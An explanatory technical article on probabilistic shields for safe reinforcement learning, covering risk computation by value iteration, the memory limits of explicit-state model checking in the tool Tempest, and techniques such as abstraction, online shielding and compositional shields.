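# Explicit-state and symbolic model checking for shielded reinforcement learning in large state spaces

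## What is a shield, and what has to be computed to build one?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for picking actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The agent finds out what an action does by trying it, so nothing in this procedure prevents accidents while it learns. Designers can penalize accidents, but that doesn't guarantee that even a fully trained agent will avoid them.

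A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions, both in training and in later use. Engineers compute it in advance from a model of the environment and a safety property, which is a precise statement of what must not happen. The idea comes from formal methods, the field of computer science that uses mathematical models to prove things about systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem et al., 2017) applied a technique for supervising conventional controllers to a learning agent. Its shields blocked every action that could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer et al., 2018) relaxed this by blocking only the actions whose probability of leading to a violation is too high. It computed those probabilities with model checking, a family of algorithms that determine whether, or how probably,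 a model satisfies a property.

*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of the same name that implements the method and is built on the model checker Storm. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write that they know of no other available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Tempest stores the model's states one by one, which they say is why shielded reinforcement learning has been limited to small state spaces. They plan to move to symbolic model checking, which stores whole sets of states as a single diagram or formula. How much that could help depends on what the computation has to produce.

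### The model and the safety property

Whether an action is unsafe depends on what can follow it, so the computation starts from a model, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid. In one cell beside a building, the command "north" moves the drone north with probability p, but the wind blows it into the building with probability 1 − p. The distribution depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so the state must include anything about the past that affects the future.

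The MDP used to build a shield, called the safety-relevant abstraction, is usually smaller than the one in which the agent learns. Engineers leave out the drone's destination and the outside temperature, for example, because they don't affect collisions. A translation function maps each of the agent's observations to a state of the smaller model. The shield's guarantees hold only for this model, so if a hazardous state is labelled harmless in the model, the shield will let the agent enter it.

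In the simplest case, the safety property is a list of unsafe states, such as all those in which the drone is inside a building. Properties can also describe behaviour over time, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a valve that, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Standard constructions turn such a rule into a small automaton, which follows the run and enters an error state when the rule is broken. The automaton's state is then added to the state of the model. Breaking the rule now means reaching an unsafe state, and the rest of the computation stays the same.

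Sometimes nobody has trustworthy probabilities for part of an environment, such as a second drone whose pilot may be careless or hostile. This case can be modelled as a stochastic game, which is an MDP in which an opponent chooses the action in some of the states. The computation assumes that the opponent always chooses the worst action for the agent, so the guarantee holds however the real opponent behaves. Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a small grid with a patrolling adversary, using a shield that tolerated no risk. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training.

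### Blocking before the choice or after it

A pre-shield acts before the agent has chosen. It offers a list of allowed actions, and the agent picks from that list. A post-shield acts once the agent has chosen: it lets a safe action through and replaces a bad one. (Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shields.)

The learning algorithm often determines whether to use a pre-shield or a post-shield. A pre-shield requires an algorithm that accepts a mask, which marks each action as allowed or not. Several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including a finished policy that no longer learns. But when the shield replaces an action, the reward follows from an action the agent did not propose, which can distort what the agent learns. Könighofer and colleagues therefore advise crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed.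 The designer of a post-shield must also choose what replaces an unsafe action. The replacement could be a fixed manoeuvre such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action the agent rates highest.

The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield hardly affects the computation, because both use the same numbers. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pre-shield's list is the set of actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged, and that adding a replacement rule to a pre-shield gives a post-shield.

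### Risk, horizon and threshold

Each of those numbers is the risk of an action, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking that action and then acting as safely as possible. We assume the safest behavior afterward because the shield will still be in place at the next step and can steer the agent to safety, so the risk includes only danger that later actions cannot avoid.

The horizon h is the number of future steps over which risk counts, and it may be unbounded. Write V(s, h) for the minimal risk of state s, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps under the safest possible behaviour. For a state s and an action a,

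risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over all successors s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Each successor thus contributes its own minimal risk with one step fewer, weighted by how probable it is. The minimal risk of a state is in turn the smallest risk among its actions:

V(s, h) = min over a of risk(s, a, h)

An unsafe state has V = 1 for every h, and every other state has V = 0 when no steps remain. In a stochastic game, the minimum becomes a maximum in the states that the opponent controls. Value iteration solves these equations by starting from horizon 0 and updating every state's value from the values of its successors, once for each further step. Könighofer and colleagues give its running time as linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

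The shield allows an action if its risk is at or below a threshold. In some states no action meets the threshold, so the shield allows the least risky actions because the agent has to do something.

A small example model has two ordinary states, "far" and "near", and one unsafe state, "crash". In "far", the agent can wait, which keeps it in "far", or go, which moves it to "near". In "near", it can go back, which returns it to "far" with probability 0.95 and crashes with probability 0.05, or stay, which keeps it in "near" with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2.

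With one step left, waiting and going both have risk 0, because neither can crash at once. Going back has risk 0.05 and staying has risk 0.2. The minimal risks at horizon 1 are therefore 0 for "far" and 0.05 for "near". Feeding these into the formula gives the risks for horizon 2:

- wait: 1 · 0 = 0
- go: 1 · 0.05 = 0.05
- back: 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.05
- stay: 0.8 · 0.05 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.24

Applying the two thresholds to the horizon-2 risks gives two different shields.

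| State | Action | Risk, horizon 1 | Risk, horizon 2 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| far | wait | 0 | 0 | allowed | allowed |
| far | go | 0 | 0.05 | allowed | blocked |
| near | back | 0.05 | 0.05 | allowed | allowed as fallback |
| near | stay | 0.2 | 0.24 | blocked | blocked |

With a threshold of 0.05, the agent may approach but must turn back once it is near. With a threshold of 0.01, it cannot approach at all. If it starts near, neither action meets the threshold, so the shield lets it turn back because that is less risky. The "go" row shows why looking one step ahead is not enough, since the action looks harmless at horizon 1 and the danger it leads to appears only at horizon 2.

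A longer horizon changes nothing here, because an agent that waits in "far" is safe forever. Few real systems have such a safe state. If waiting also crashed with probability 0.001 at each step, the minimal risk of "far" over 20 steps would be about 0.02, so a sensible threshold would still be possible. Over an unbounded horizon, every action would have a risk of 1, so no threshold could separate safer actions from riskier ones. This is why Könighofer and colleagues often consider a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

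Their drone experiments show the effect of the threshold. The wind blew the drone off course with probability 0.05, the horizon was 20 steps, and the shields had thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. With threshold 0, the agent learned to fly all the way around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. With the two looser shields, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded agent would. It also learned faster and got more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield.

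Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead. Their shield compares each action with the safest one in the same state. Given a factor c between 0 and 1, it allows an action if c times its risk is no greater than the smallest risk available there. The safest action always passes, so no fallback is needed. A higher c makes the shield stricter, and c = 0 blocks nothing. In the example, c = 0.2 allows staying near, since 0.2 · 0.24 = 0.048 is below 0.05. The same c blocks going from "far", which has risk 0.05, because waiting there has risk 0 and any action with positive risk therefore fails the test. The relative rule can thus block an action that is less risky than one it allows in another state. Both rules test one action at a time, and passing the test at every step does not by itself bound the risk of a whole run.

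### When no risk is acceptable

The earlier, absolute kind of shield does not use probabilities. It treats the environment as an opponent in a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and the opponent then picks any outcome that is possible in the model, however improbable. A state is dangerous if the opponent can force the game from there into an unsafe state. The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can avoid unsafe states indefinitely. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game inside the winning region whatever the opponent does.

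The computation works backwards from the unsafe states. It adds every state in which the opponent can answer each of the agent's actions with a move into the set collected so far, and repeats this until there are no new states to add. The total time is linear in the size of the game graph. In the example, "near" joins the set in the first round, because both going back and staying can crash. "Far" never joins, because waiting keeps the agent there. The winning region is "far" alone, and the only allowed action is to wait. A probabilistic shield with threshold 0 and an unbounded horizon allows the same action, because every outcome the opponent could pick has a probability above zero.

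A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how such a shield can prevent violations several seconds ahead. The tank must never run dry or reach 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. In the worst case, the tank gains 2 litres a second for three seconds, so opening the valve at 93 litres brings it to 99, while opening it at 94 brings it to the forbidden 100. The 93-litre limit was computed by solving a game with 602 states and did not appear in the specification.

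For probabilistic shields, Könighofer and colleagues use "winning region" to mean the states that have at least one action within the risk threshold. An allowed action can lead out of this region, which is impossible in the two-player game. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an action leads with probability 0.1 to a state whose minimal risk is 0.9, and is otherwise harmless. The action's risk is 0.09, so the shield allows it, but if the agent reaches that state, no action there is within the threshold. The fallback is therefore part of normal operation, and the shield also needs risk values for states outside the winning region.

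### A value for every state and action

Ordinary verification usually requires much less than a shield does. An engineer who checks a protocol wants to know the probability of an error from the initial state, and the standard query of the model checker PRISM returns only that. To see the values of other states, the user has to add a filter to the query. Value iteration computes those values along the way, but a tool can discard them afterwards or avoid computing some of them. Storm's *Engines* describes a method that avoids computing some values by exploring only the parts of the model that contribute most to the answer.

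During training, the agent may reach any state that allowed actions and chance can lead to, and the shield must immediately classify every action in that state. It has to list all the acceptable actions, not just the best one, because a shield is supposed to leave the agent as much freedom as possible. Pranger and Könighofer point out that PRISM can compute a strategy but has no built-in way to export one that allows several actions in a state, as a shield must.

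Tempest computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. Jansen and colleagues also store theirs in a lookup table. An engineer can then change the threshold without solving the model again, but a new horizon or property requires a new computation. If the threshold is permanently fixed, the table can hold a yes or no for each state-action pair instead of a risk, but the risks must still be computed first. Either way, the table has one entry per state-action pair, so a method that saves memory only on the model solves only part of the memory problem.

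### Two ways of storing a model

Explicit-state storage keeps a separate entry in memory for every reachable state and every transition, usually in a sparse matrix, which records only the nonzero probabilities. Its memory use grows with the number of states and transitions.

Symbolic storage represents a set of states, or a function that assigns a number to every state, as one diagram or formula. The size of that diagram or formula depends on how regular the set or function is, so a very large model can have a more compact representation than a much smaller model.

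"Symbolic" has a second meaning in this field. Engineers usually write their models in the PRISM modelling language, as a short text that declares variables and gives rules for how they change. For example, a rule can specify that an agent on a slippery tile slides sideways with probability 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer call such texts symbolic models because they describe the states without listing them. The text does not determine how a tool stores the model when solving it. According to PRISM's *Computation engines*, the same file can go to an engine that lists the states or to one that works on diagrams throughout, and Storm by default expands it into a sparse matrix. Tempest starts from a symbolic model in this sense but solves it by listing its states.

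## Why does listing every state stop working as the environment grows?

Adding another vehicle to a grid takes a few more lines in a PRISM file, but it multiplies the number of states Tempest derives from that file by the number of cells the new vehicle can occupy, because each existing state needs a copy for each of those cells. Researchers call this state explosion. Its effect depends on what the tool has to hold in memory at each stage.

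### From a model file to a table of risks

Pranger and Könighofer present TempestPy, a Python library that runs Tempest from inside an ordinary training script. Previously, users had to parse Tempest's output and connect it to their training code themselves. The user supplies a model file, a safety property and a threshold. The property might be the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. At this point the computer holds only the short text of the model file.

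The next stage turns this text into a list of states. Tempest is an extension of Storm, and Storm's explicit-state method, the sparse engine, first explores every state the model can reach. Starting from the initial state, it finds the actions the rules allow, computes the successors of each action and checks whether it has already found them. It numbers each new state and adds it to a queue, then repeats these steps for each queued state until the queue is empty. Memory now holds the queue and the set of all states found so far, with each state stored as the values of its variables. The program checks this set for every successor it generates, so the whole set must stay quickly accessible.

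The program builds the sparse matrix from the same exploration. Each row represents one action in one state, and each entry in the row stores the index of a successor state and the probability of reaching it.

Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015), in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, point out that such a format discards all information about the inner structure of the states. The state "agent at (3, 7), van at (12, 2)" becomes a row number. Any regularity in the model must therefore be written out in full in the matrix. On a 20 by 20 grid with two other vehicles, the rule for how the agent slips on one particular cell may be a single line of the model file, but the matrix repeats that rule's probabilities for each of the 160,000 ways to place the other two vehicles.

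Value iteration then runs over the matrix. With a finite horizon, it needs two vectors, or lists with one number per state. One holds the minimal risks for the horizon just finished, and the other holds those for the horizon one step longer. If the program overwrote a single vector instead, one update could include danger from several steps ahead, and the step count would be wrong. With an unbounded horizon, one vector is enough. Hartmanns and Hermanns note that the order of the updates doesn't affect the correctness of the result there, so the program can overwrite old values as it goes.

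The last pass computes the risk of every action in every state and stores the results in a table. *TEMPEST* shows a few lines of such a table from a warehouse example. One line describes a state by two pairs of coordinates, (1, 0) and (3, 4), and a variable called "move". It lists two allowed actions, east with a 0.9 probability of staying safe and west with a probability of 1, so their risks are 0.1 and 0.

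TempestPy reads the table at every training step, after the translation function has identified the current state. A program can therefore delete the matrix once it has the risks, but it has to keep the table and a way to find the right row.

### The arithmetic for a 20 by 20 grid

Suppose the agent shares a grid of 400 cells with k other vehicles, and a state records only the positions of the agent and the other vehicles. If every combination of positions can occur, there are 400^(k+1) states.

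If the agent has 4 actions in every state and each action has 3 possible successors, there are 12 transitions per state. Each transition takes 16 bytes, 8 for the probability and 8 for the number of the successor. (A 4-byte number can distinguish only about 4.3 billion states, which is too few for k = 3.) The matrix therefore needs 192 bytes per state. Two value vectors with 8-byte entries add 16 bytes per state, and a table with four 8-byte risks adds 32. The total is 240 bytes per state, not counting the set of explored states and the queue.

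| Other vehicles | States | Matrix | Two value vectors | Risk table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 31 MB | 2.6 MB | 5.1 MB | 38 MB |
| 2 | 64 million | 12.3 GB | 1.0 GB | 2.0 GB | 15.4 GB |
| 3 | 25.6 billion | 4.9 TB | 410 GB | 819 GB | 6.1 TB |

With one other vehicle, the computation fits in a phone's memory. With two, it needs a well-equipped desktop computer, and with three, even a server with 2 TB of memory has far too little. Adding memory helps little, since each additional vehicle multiplies the amount needed by 400.

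The figure of 16 bytes per transition is realistic, if slightly low. Hartmanns and Hermanns report that their model checker, mcsta, uses 12 bytes for each state, 8 for each action and 24 for each successor. With 4 actions and 3 successors each, that comes to 332 bytes per state for the matrix alone. The 24 bytes include a reward, which a shield doesn't need, so an implementation for shields could use less memory. They also measured memory use on general model-checking problems, including network protocols, none of which involved shields. On one protocol model with 12.1 million states, mcsta used 2.6 GB, or about 215 bytes per state, and a version with 84.9 million states exceeded the machine's 8 GB. Models differ in their numbers of actions and successors, so the close match with 240 bytes is partly luck, but the order of magnitude seems right.

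The assumption of 3 successors per action is more doubtful. It underestimates the matrix's size if several other vehicles move at random at the same time as the agent, because their possible moves multiply. Suppose the agent's moves are certain and each other vehicle has 3 possible next cells. An action then has 3 successors for k = 1, 9 for k = 2 and 27 for k = 3. The matrix grows to 37 GB with two other vehicles and 44 TB with three. A modeller can avoid this by letting the vehicles move in turn, but the state must then record whose turn it is, which multiplies the number of states by up to k + 1.

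Adding vehicles is only one way the number of states grows. If each of three vehicles, including the agent, also faces in one of four directions, the 64 million states become 4.1 billion. Halving the width of the cells instead also gives 4.1 billion, because each vehicle then has 1,600 possible positions rather than 400. Ten doors that can each be open or closed multiply the number of states by 1,024. An automaton that tracks a rule about behaviour over time multiplies it by up to the number of states in the automaton. These factors are upper limits because not every combination is reachable in practice, but most combinations occur in an open environment where everything moves independently.

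Shield models are especially prone to this problem. Bohy, Bruyère and Raskin (2014) observe in *Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* that explicit methods often run out of memory on MDPs that come from high-level descriptions or from combining several components. A shield for an agent among other vehicles usually starts from such a model. Leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety makes the model smaller, but the positions of the other vehicles have to stay because the agent could hit those vehicles.

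### Linear time in an exponential number of states

The running time of value iteration is linear in the number of states, and an algorithm that has to give every state a value can hardly do better. But engineers enlarge a model by adding variables, and the number of states is exponential in the number of variables. A model with 30 on/off variables has up to about 1 billion states, and one with 40 has up to about 1 trillion. The running time of value iteration is therefore exponential in the length of the model file.

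Each pass of value iteration reads every transition once, and a horizon of 20 steps takes 20 passes. For the grid, suppose each action has 3 successors and a program handles 100 million transitions per second, with all the memory it needs. The 20 passes take less than half a second with one other vehicle, about two and a half minutes with two, 17 hours with three, and more than nine months with four. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle one more vehicle, or ten more on/off variables, in the same time.

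Memory usually runs out first. An engineer might well accept a 17-hour wait for a computation that runs only once, but few have the roughly 6 TB of memory it needs. The 17-hour estimate also assumes a fixed horizon. For an unbounded horizon, the program keeps making passes until the values hardly change, which can take many more than 20.

According to Storm's documentation, building a model in the sparse engine is rather slow and uses a lot of memory, but the numerical computation that follows tends to be fast. This speed comes from the matrix, which gives direct access to any entry. The explicit method therefore works very well for models that fit in memory, and Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, recommend sparse matrices for small and moderately sized ones.

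### Stored model and stored numbers

State explosion affects every kind of model checking, but it is worse for the probabilistic kind. A program that only checks whether an error is possible can examine states as it discovers them and stop at the first error. It has to record which states it has visited, but it doesn't need to keep their transitions.

Value iteration can't work like this, because a state's value depends on the values of its successors, which change from pass to pass, so it has to revisit the same transitions repeatedly. Hahn and Hartmanns (2020), in *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore call probabilistic model checking "doubly affected". The program must store the whole state space, including its probabilities, and must also keep vectors of values for all the states and update them repeatedly. The developers of Storm likewise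 describe probabilistic model checking as harder than ordinary model checking, because most techniques need the full system in memory and have to solve very large systems of equations.

A shield also needs memory for the table of risks. In the grid example, the matrix takes 80% of the memory, and the vectors and the table take the other 20%. With three other vehicles, the vectors and the table would still take 1.2 TB even if the matrix were compressed to nothing. Compressing the model alone would therefore cut memory use by at most a factor of five, while adding another vehicle multiplies it by 400. To save more, a symbolic method also has to store the risk values compactly, which is harder because they can differ from one state to the next even where the model is perfectly regular.

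### Where Tempest stands

Tempest's published experiments lie at the small end of this range. In the 2021 warehouse example, robots move among 2 to 20 rows of three shelves, and the shield looks 14 steps ahead. The models had between 5,184 and 186,624 states. These are the squares of 72 and 432, which would be consistent with two robots on floors with 72 and 432 free positions. If that is the setup, a third robot on the largest floor would bring the model to about 81 million states. The experiments measured how long Tempest took to compute its shields, not the largest model it could handle.

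In their June 2026 paper, Pranger and Könighofer say that all of Tempest's shield queries, for both MDPs and stochastic games, are limited to small state spaces. They don't define "small", but the arithmetic above suggests that the limit on an ordinary computer is somewhere in the tens of millions of states. They were still planning a symbolic version and gave no date for it.

Some of the groundwork for a symbolic Tempest exists in stormpy, the Python interface to Storm, which TempestPy extends. Stormpy's documentation shows how to build a model symbolically and then convert it into a sparse one. This can save memory while the program explores the states, but the conversion still produces the full matrix, which has to fit in memory. For the larger grids, a symbolic Tempest would have to compute the risks without building that matrix, then store them in a form the agent can look up during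 training.

### Limits that better storage would not remove

Two other obstacles also keep shields away from complicated environments, and it is easy to blame them on state explosion.

A shield needs a correct model, however the tool stores it. In the earlier example, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 lets the agent turn back from "near" because the risk in the model is exactly 0.05. If the true probability of a crash is 0.15, the shield still allows the move. Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models a formidable challenge, partly because few people who work on reinforcement learning know the PRISM language. Their partial remedy is MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid environments with an automatic translation into PRISM, which ensures that the model matches the environment. They plan similar translations for robotics and multi-agent libraries, but outside such libraries somebody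 still has to write the model and justify its probabilities.

Symbolic storage could help a little here. Engineers sometimes simplify a model only to fit it in memory, and with more room they could keep the details. But a more detailed model also has more probabilities to get right.

The other obstacle is that many real quantities are continuous. A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so its states can't all be listed. To use Tempest, an engineer has to divide each quantity into intervals, and the translation function assigns every observation to one of the boxes these intervals form. With 50 intervals for each of four quantities (two position coordinates, speed and heading), the car alone has 6.25 million states. Halving the width of the intervals raises this to 100 million.

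A symbolic method might store the finer division in much less memory, but it can't undo the rounding. Two positions in the same box count as one state, so the shield treats them alike even if one is much closer to a wall. The guarantee carries over to the real car only if the probabilities chosen for a box are valid, or at least cautious enough, for every point in it. Other tools handle continuous quantities directly. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes Tempest as a tool for discrete systems and presents one that computes shields for stochastic hybrid systems, where some quantities change continuously and others jump.

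## How far can explicit-state shielding be stretched?

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and others, states that current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer, who both co-wrote the review, write that Tempest is limited to small state spaces. The two statements don't contradict each other because they refer to counts of different things.

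### What the billions refer to

The review's source for the billions is *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), a later version of the 2018 paper with the same experiments. Its largest example is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. Jansen and colleagues give about 10^50 states for a model of the whole game and about 10^12 (a trillion) for the safety-relevant abstraction. Storm solved a large number of separate models with about 10^6 states each, rather than either of these larger models.

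None of these figures is in the billions, but a model of a million states clearly doesn't qualify, so the claim must refer to the environment that the shield covers. No program held a model as large as that environment in memory. At the 240 bytes per state estimated earlier for the grid, a million states take 240 MB and a trillion take 240 TB. The models that Storm solved are also small in Tempest's sense, but Jansen and colleagues used them to cover a huge environment.

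An engineer can stretch explicit-state shielding further by leaving out variables, looking only at the near future, splitting the model into parts or, for continuous systems, choosing a better grid. Each method weakens the guarantee in a different way.

### Leaving out what does not affect safety

Each dot in Pac-Man is either present or eaten, so every dot doubles the number of states. The dots determine the score but don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, so an abstraction that leaves them out gives the same risks. The full model is 10^38 times as large as the abstraction, which is about the increase that 126 dots would produce. Jansen and colleagues report that their abstractions were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models.

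This saving costs no accuracy unless the omitted variables do affect safety, as they would if the ghosts sped up when few dots remained.

Jansen and colleagues also simplified the ghosts, which does reduce accuracy. They watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each corridor, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was: near or far, north or south, east or west. They used these frequencies as the probabilities in the model. They can reuse the same ghost model in any maze, but a ghost that responds to Pac-Man's exact position will behave differently from its model, so the risks are only estimates.

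An engineer can also shield only part of the environment, but the agent is then unrestrained everywhere else. In the same study, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse where other forklifts crowded around the exit. The shield covered only the crossings closest to the exit. Without a shield, the forklift completed 16% of its training runs successfully. Shielding two crossings raised this to 31%, four to 59% and eight to 71%. Covering more crossings made little difference.

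### Looking only at the near future

Without the dots, the Pac-Man model still has a trillion states. A finite horizon allows a further reduction, because the risk over the next 10 steps depends only on the states the game can reach in that time. Jansen and colleagues built a small model around each situation in which Pac-Man has to choose, solved it and saved the result. They could leave out any ghost too far away to reach Pac-Man within the horizon.

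This gives the same risks as solving the whole model for the same horizon and needs little memory. But neighbouring models overlap, so the program repeats much of its work. The largest maze took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about six hours on a single processor core.

Most of those situations may never come up. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the shield while the agent is running, and only for its next decision. Their method suits agents that have time between decisions, such as a robot that has entered a corridor and has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end.

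As soon as the robot enters the corridor, the program works out every situation the robot could meet at the next junction, given what the other agents might do in the meantime. It extends each situation by h more steps, which gives a small MDP. Each state of this MDP includes the time elapsed, so no run can return to an earlier state, and the program can compute the risk of every action available at the junction in a single backward pass. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the actions that are too risky. The program never builds the full model or a table of all its states.

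Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, played in a maze. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off its opponent, and it loses if it runs into the other snake or itself. They timed 200 shield computations for each setting, with horizons from 10 to 29 and snakes of length 10 and 15.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
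|---|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| close to 30 | over 10 seconds | minutes |

Computation time grew exponentially with the horizon but hardly changed with the length of the snakes, even though longer snakes make the full game exponentially larger. The time therefore depends on how much can happen near the agent in the next few steps, and the rest of the environment can be almost any size. With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without a shield.

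The method's computing time has no upper limit, so the agent may reach the junction before the computation finishes. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent can wait, which rules out a car on a motorway. They also expect it to fail if the agent has to decide at every step, because there would be almost no time between decisions and the number of possible futures would explode even over a short horizon.

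The computation also has to continue for as long as the agent is in use, because an agent that learns behind a shield may not learn to avoid danger itself. Könighofer and colleagues tested trained neural-network agents without a shield for 1,000 games each. The agent trained with a shield won 698 games, and the one trained without a shield won 870. With a shield in place during testing, they won 906 and 913 respectively. Tempest computes its table once, which takes a long time, while an online shield has to run a shorter computation at every junction.

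The guarantee covers only the next h steps, so the agent can still move into a situation in which every action is dangerous. Another, less obvious weakness is that the computed risk is an average over the positions the opponent might have reached by the time of the decision. Suppose an action is harmless if the opponent turns left, which has probability 0.9, and has a risk of 0.5 if the opponent turns right. The average risk is 0.05, so a shield with that threshold allows the action even if the opponent has already turned right. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recompute the shield after each of the opponent's decisions if there is enough time left.

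### Splitting the model into parts

Even with a short horizon, the Pac-Man models would have been too large, because four ghosts near Pac-Man multiply the number of states. Jansen and colleagues therefore computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. If one ghost catches Pac-Man with probability a and another with probability b, the combined risk is a + b − ab, so risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.28. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the six-hour computation covered only one ghost and that the program combined the results during play.

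The formula can underestimate risk. Jansen and colleagues justify it by saying that a crash with one ghost is independent of a crash with another, which is true for a fixed route through the maze if the ghosts don't react to each other. But the risk of an action is calculated assuming that the agent then behaves as safely as possible, and the safest way to escape one ghost may lead straight to another. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with no side exits and a ghost is approaching from each end. He could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so both separate risks are 0 and the formula gives 0, but the true risk is 1.

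If the agent's own moves are deterministic and the ghosts move independently of each other, the formula never overestimates the risk, and it can greatly underestimate it. A shield that uses it may therefore allow actions whose true risk is well above the threshold.

The results are at least consistent with this problem.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
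|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | 0% | 0% |

Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three and four ghosts to the horizon, because 10 steps are too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately probably makes this worse, because a model with a single ghost cannot represent being surrounded. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The shield still helped in the largest maze, where it raised the average score from −129 to 340 by saving Pac-Man often enough that he collected more dots.

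Absolute shields are easier to split because they use yes-or-no decisions rather than probabilities. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits them for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. Such an agent must track all the states it could be in, and its shield needs a decision for each possible set of states. A model with n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets, so even a few hundred states can be too many.

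Carr and colleagues divide the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each part contains its own states and those just across its border, where its model ends. They compute a shield for each part and allow an action only if every shield allows it. They prove that no run allowed by the combined shield can reach a forbidden state, provided the parts cover every state and include every possible starting state.

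In one test by Carr and colleagues, the agent has to cross a grid with hidden traps. On a 16 by 16 grid, computing one shield for the whole model took 6,314 seconds, and computing it in parts took 1,504. On a 20 by 20 grid, the undivided computation ran out of time, while the divided one took 1,605 seconds. Splitting doesn't save time on very small grids. A 6 by 6 grid took 2 seconds in parts and 1 second as a whole. Carr and colleagues claim to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but the state counts they list for individual tasks mostly show smaller gains. In a task where the agent has to intercept a robot, the largest model solved whole had 9,690 states and the largest solved in parts had 49,235. In another task, though, the largest undivided model was too big to build in the time allowed.

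The combined shield is safe but may be stricter than necessary. Carr and colleagues don't know exactly where the agent will be when it enters a part, so they include more starting possibilities than can occur, and the shield may block actions because of dangers that don't exist. Each part must also be safe to enter from its neighbours, because the neighbours' models end at the border and don't cover traps beyond it.

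This method doesn't carry over directly to probabilistic shields because it considers only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. Computing risks in one part would require the risk of every state just across its border, and those risks may in turn depend on states in the first part.

When several agents all have shields, assume-guarantee reasoning can be used to compute each shield separately, as in work by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling that Carr and colleagues mention. Each shield enforces a limit on its own agent's behaviour, and the other shields are computed on the assumption that the agent stays within that limit. In a convoy of trucks, for example, each shield could prevent its truck from braking harder than a fixed limit. The shield of the truck behind then needs a model of only two trucks. If each truck has 100 states, a convoy of ten needs nine models with 10,000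 states each, whereas a single model of the whole convoy would have 10^20. The safety guarantee holds only while every truck stays within its limit, so a single truck with a human driver and no shield could invalidate it.

### Choosing a better grid for continuous systems

For a continuous system, the number of states also depends on how the engineer divides its quantities into a grid of boxes. An absolute shield allows an action in a box only if the action leads to a safe box from every point inside. If the boxes are too large, many fail this test needlessly, because one corner from which the system could reach an unsafe box makes the whole box unsafe. This can then make its neighbours unsafe, until no safe boxes remain. Smaller boxes solve the problem, but there may be far too many of them.

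Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, keep the boxes large and change the coordinates. In one example, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it from above. With height and velocity as coordinates, the shield needed 520,000 boxes and took 19 minutes to compute. Height and velocity both change while the ball is in the air, but its mechanical energy, mgp + ½mv², stays the same (m is the ball's mass, g gravity, p height and v velocity). With energy and velocity as coordinates, a ball in the air therefore moves parallel to the grid lines. The new shield needed 650 boxes and took 1.3 seconds to compute.

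The coordinates need to be chosen carefully. If they are energy and height, every box becomes unsafe, because those two numbers don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

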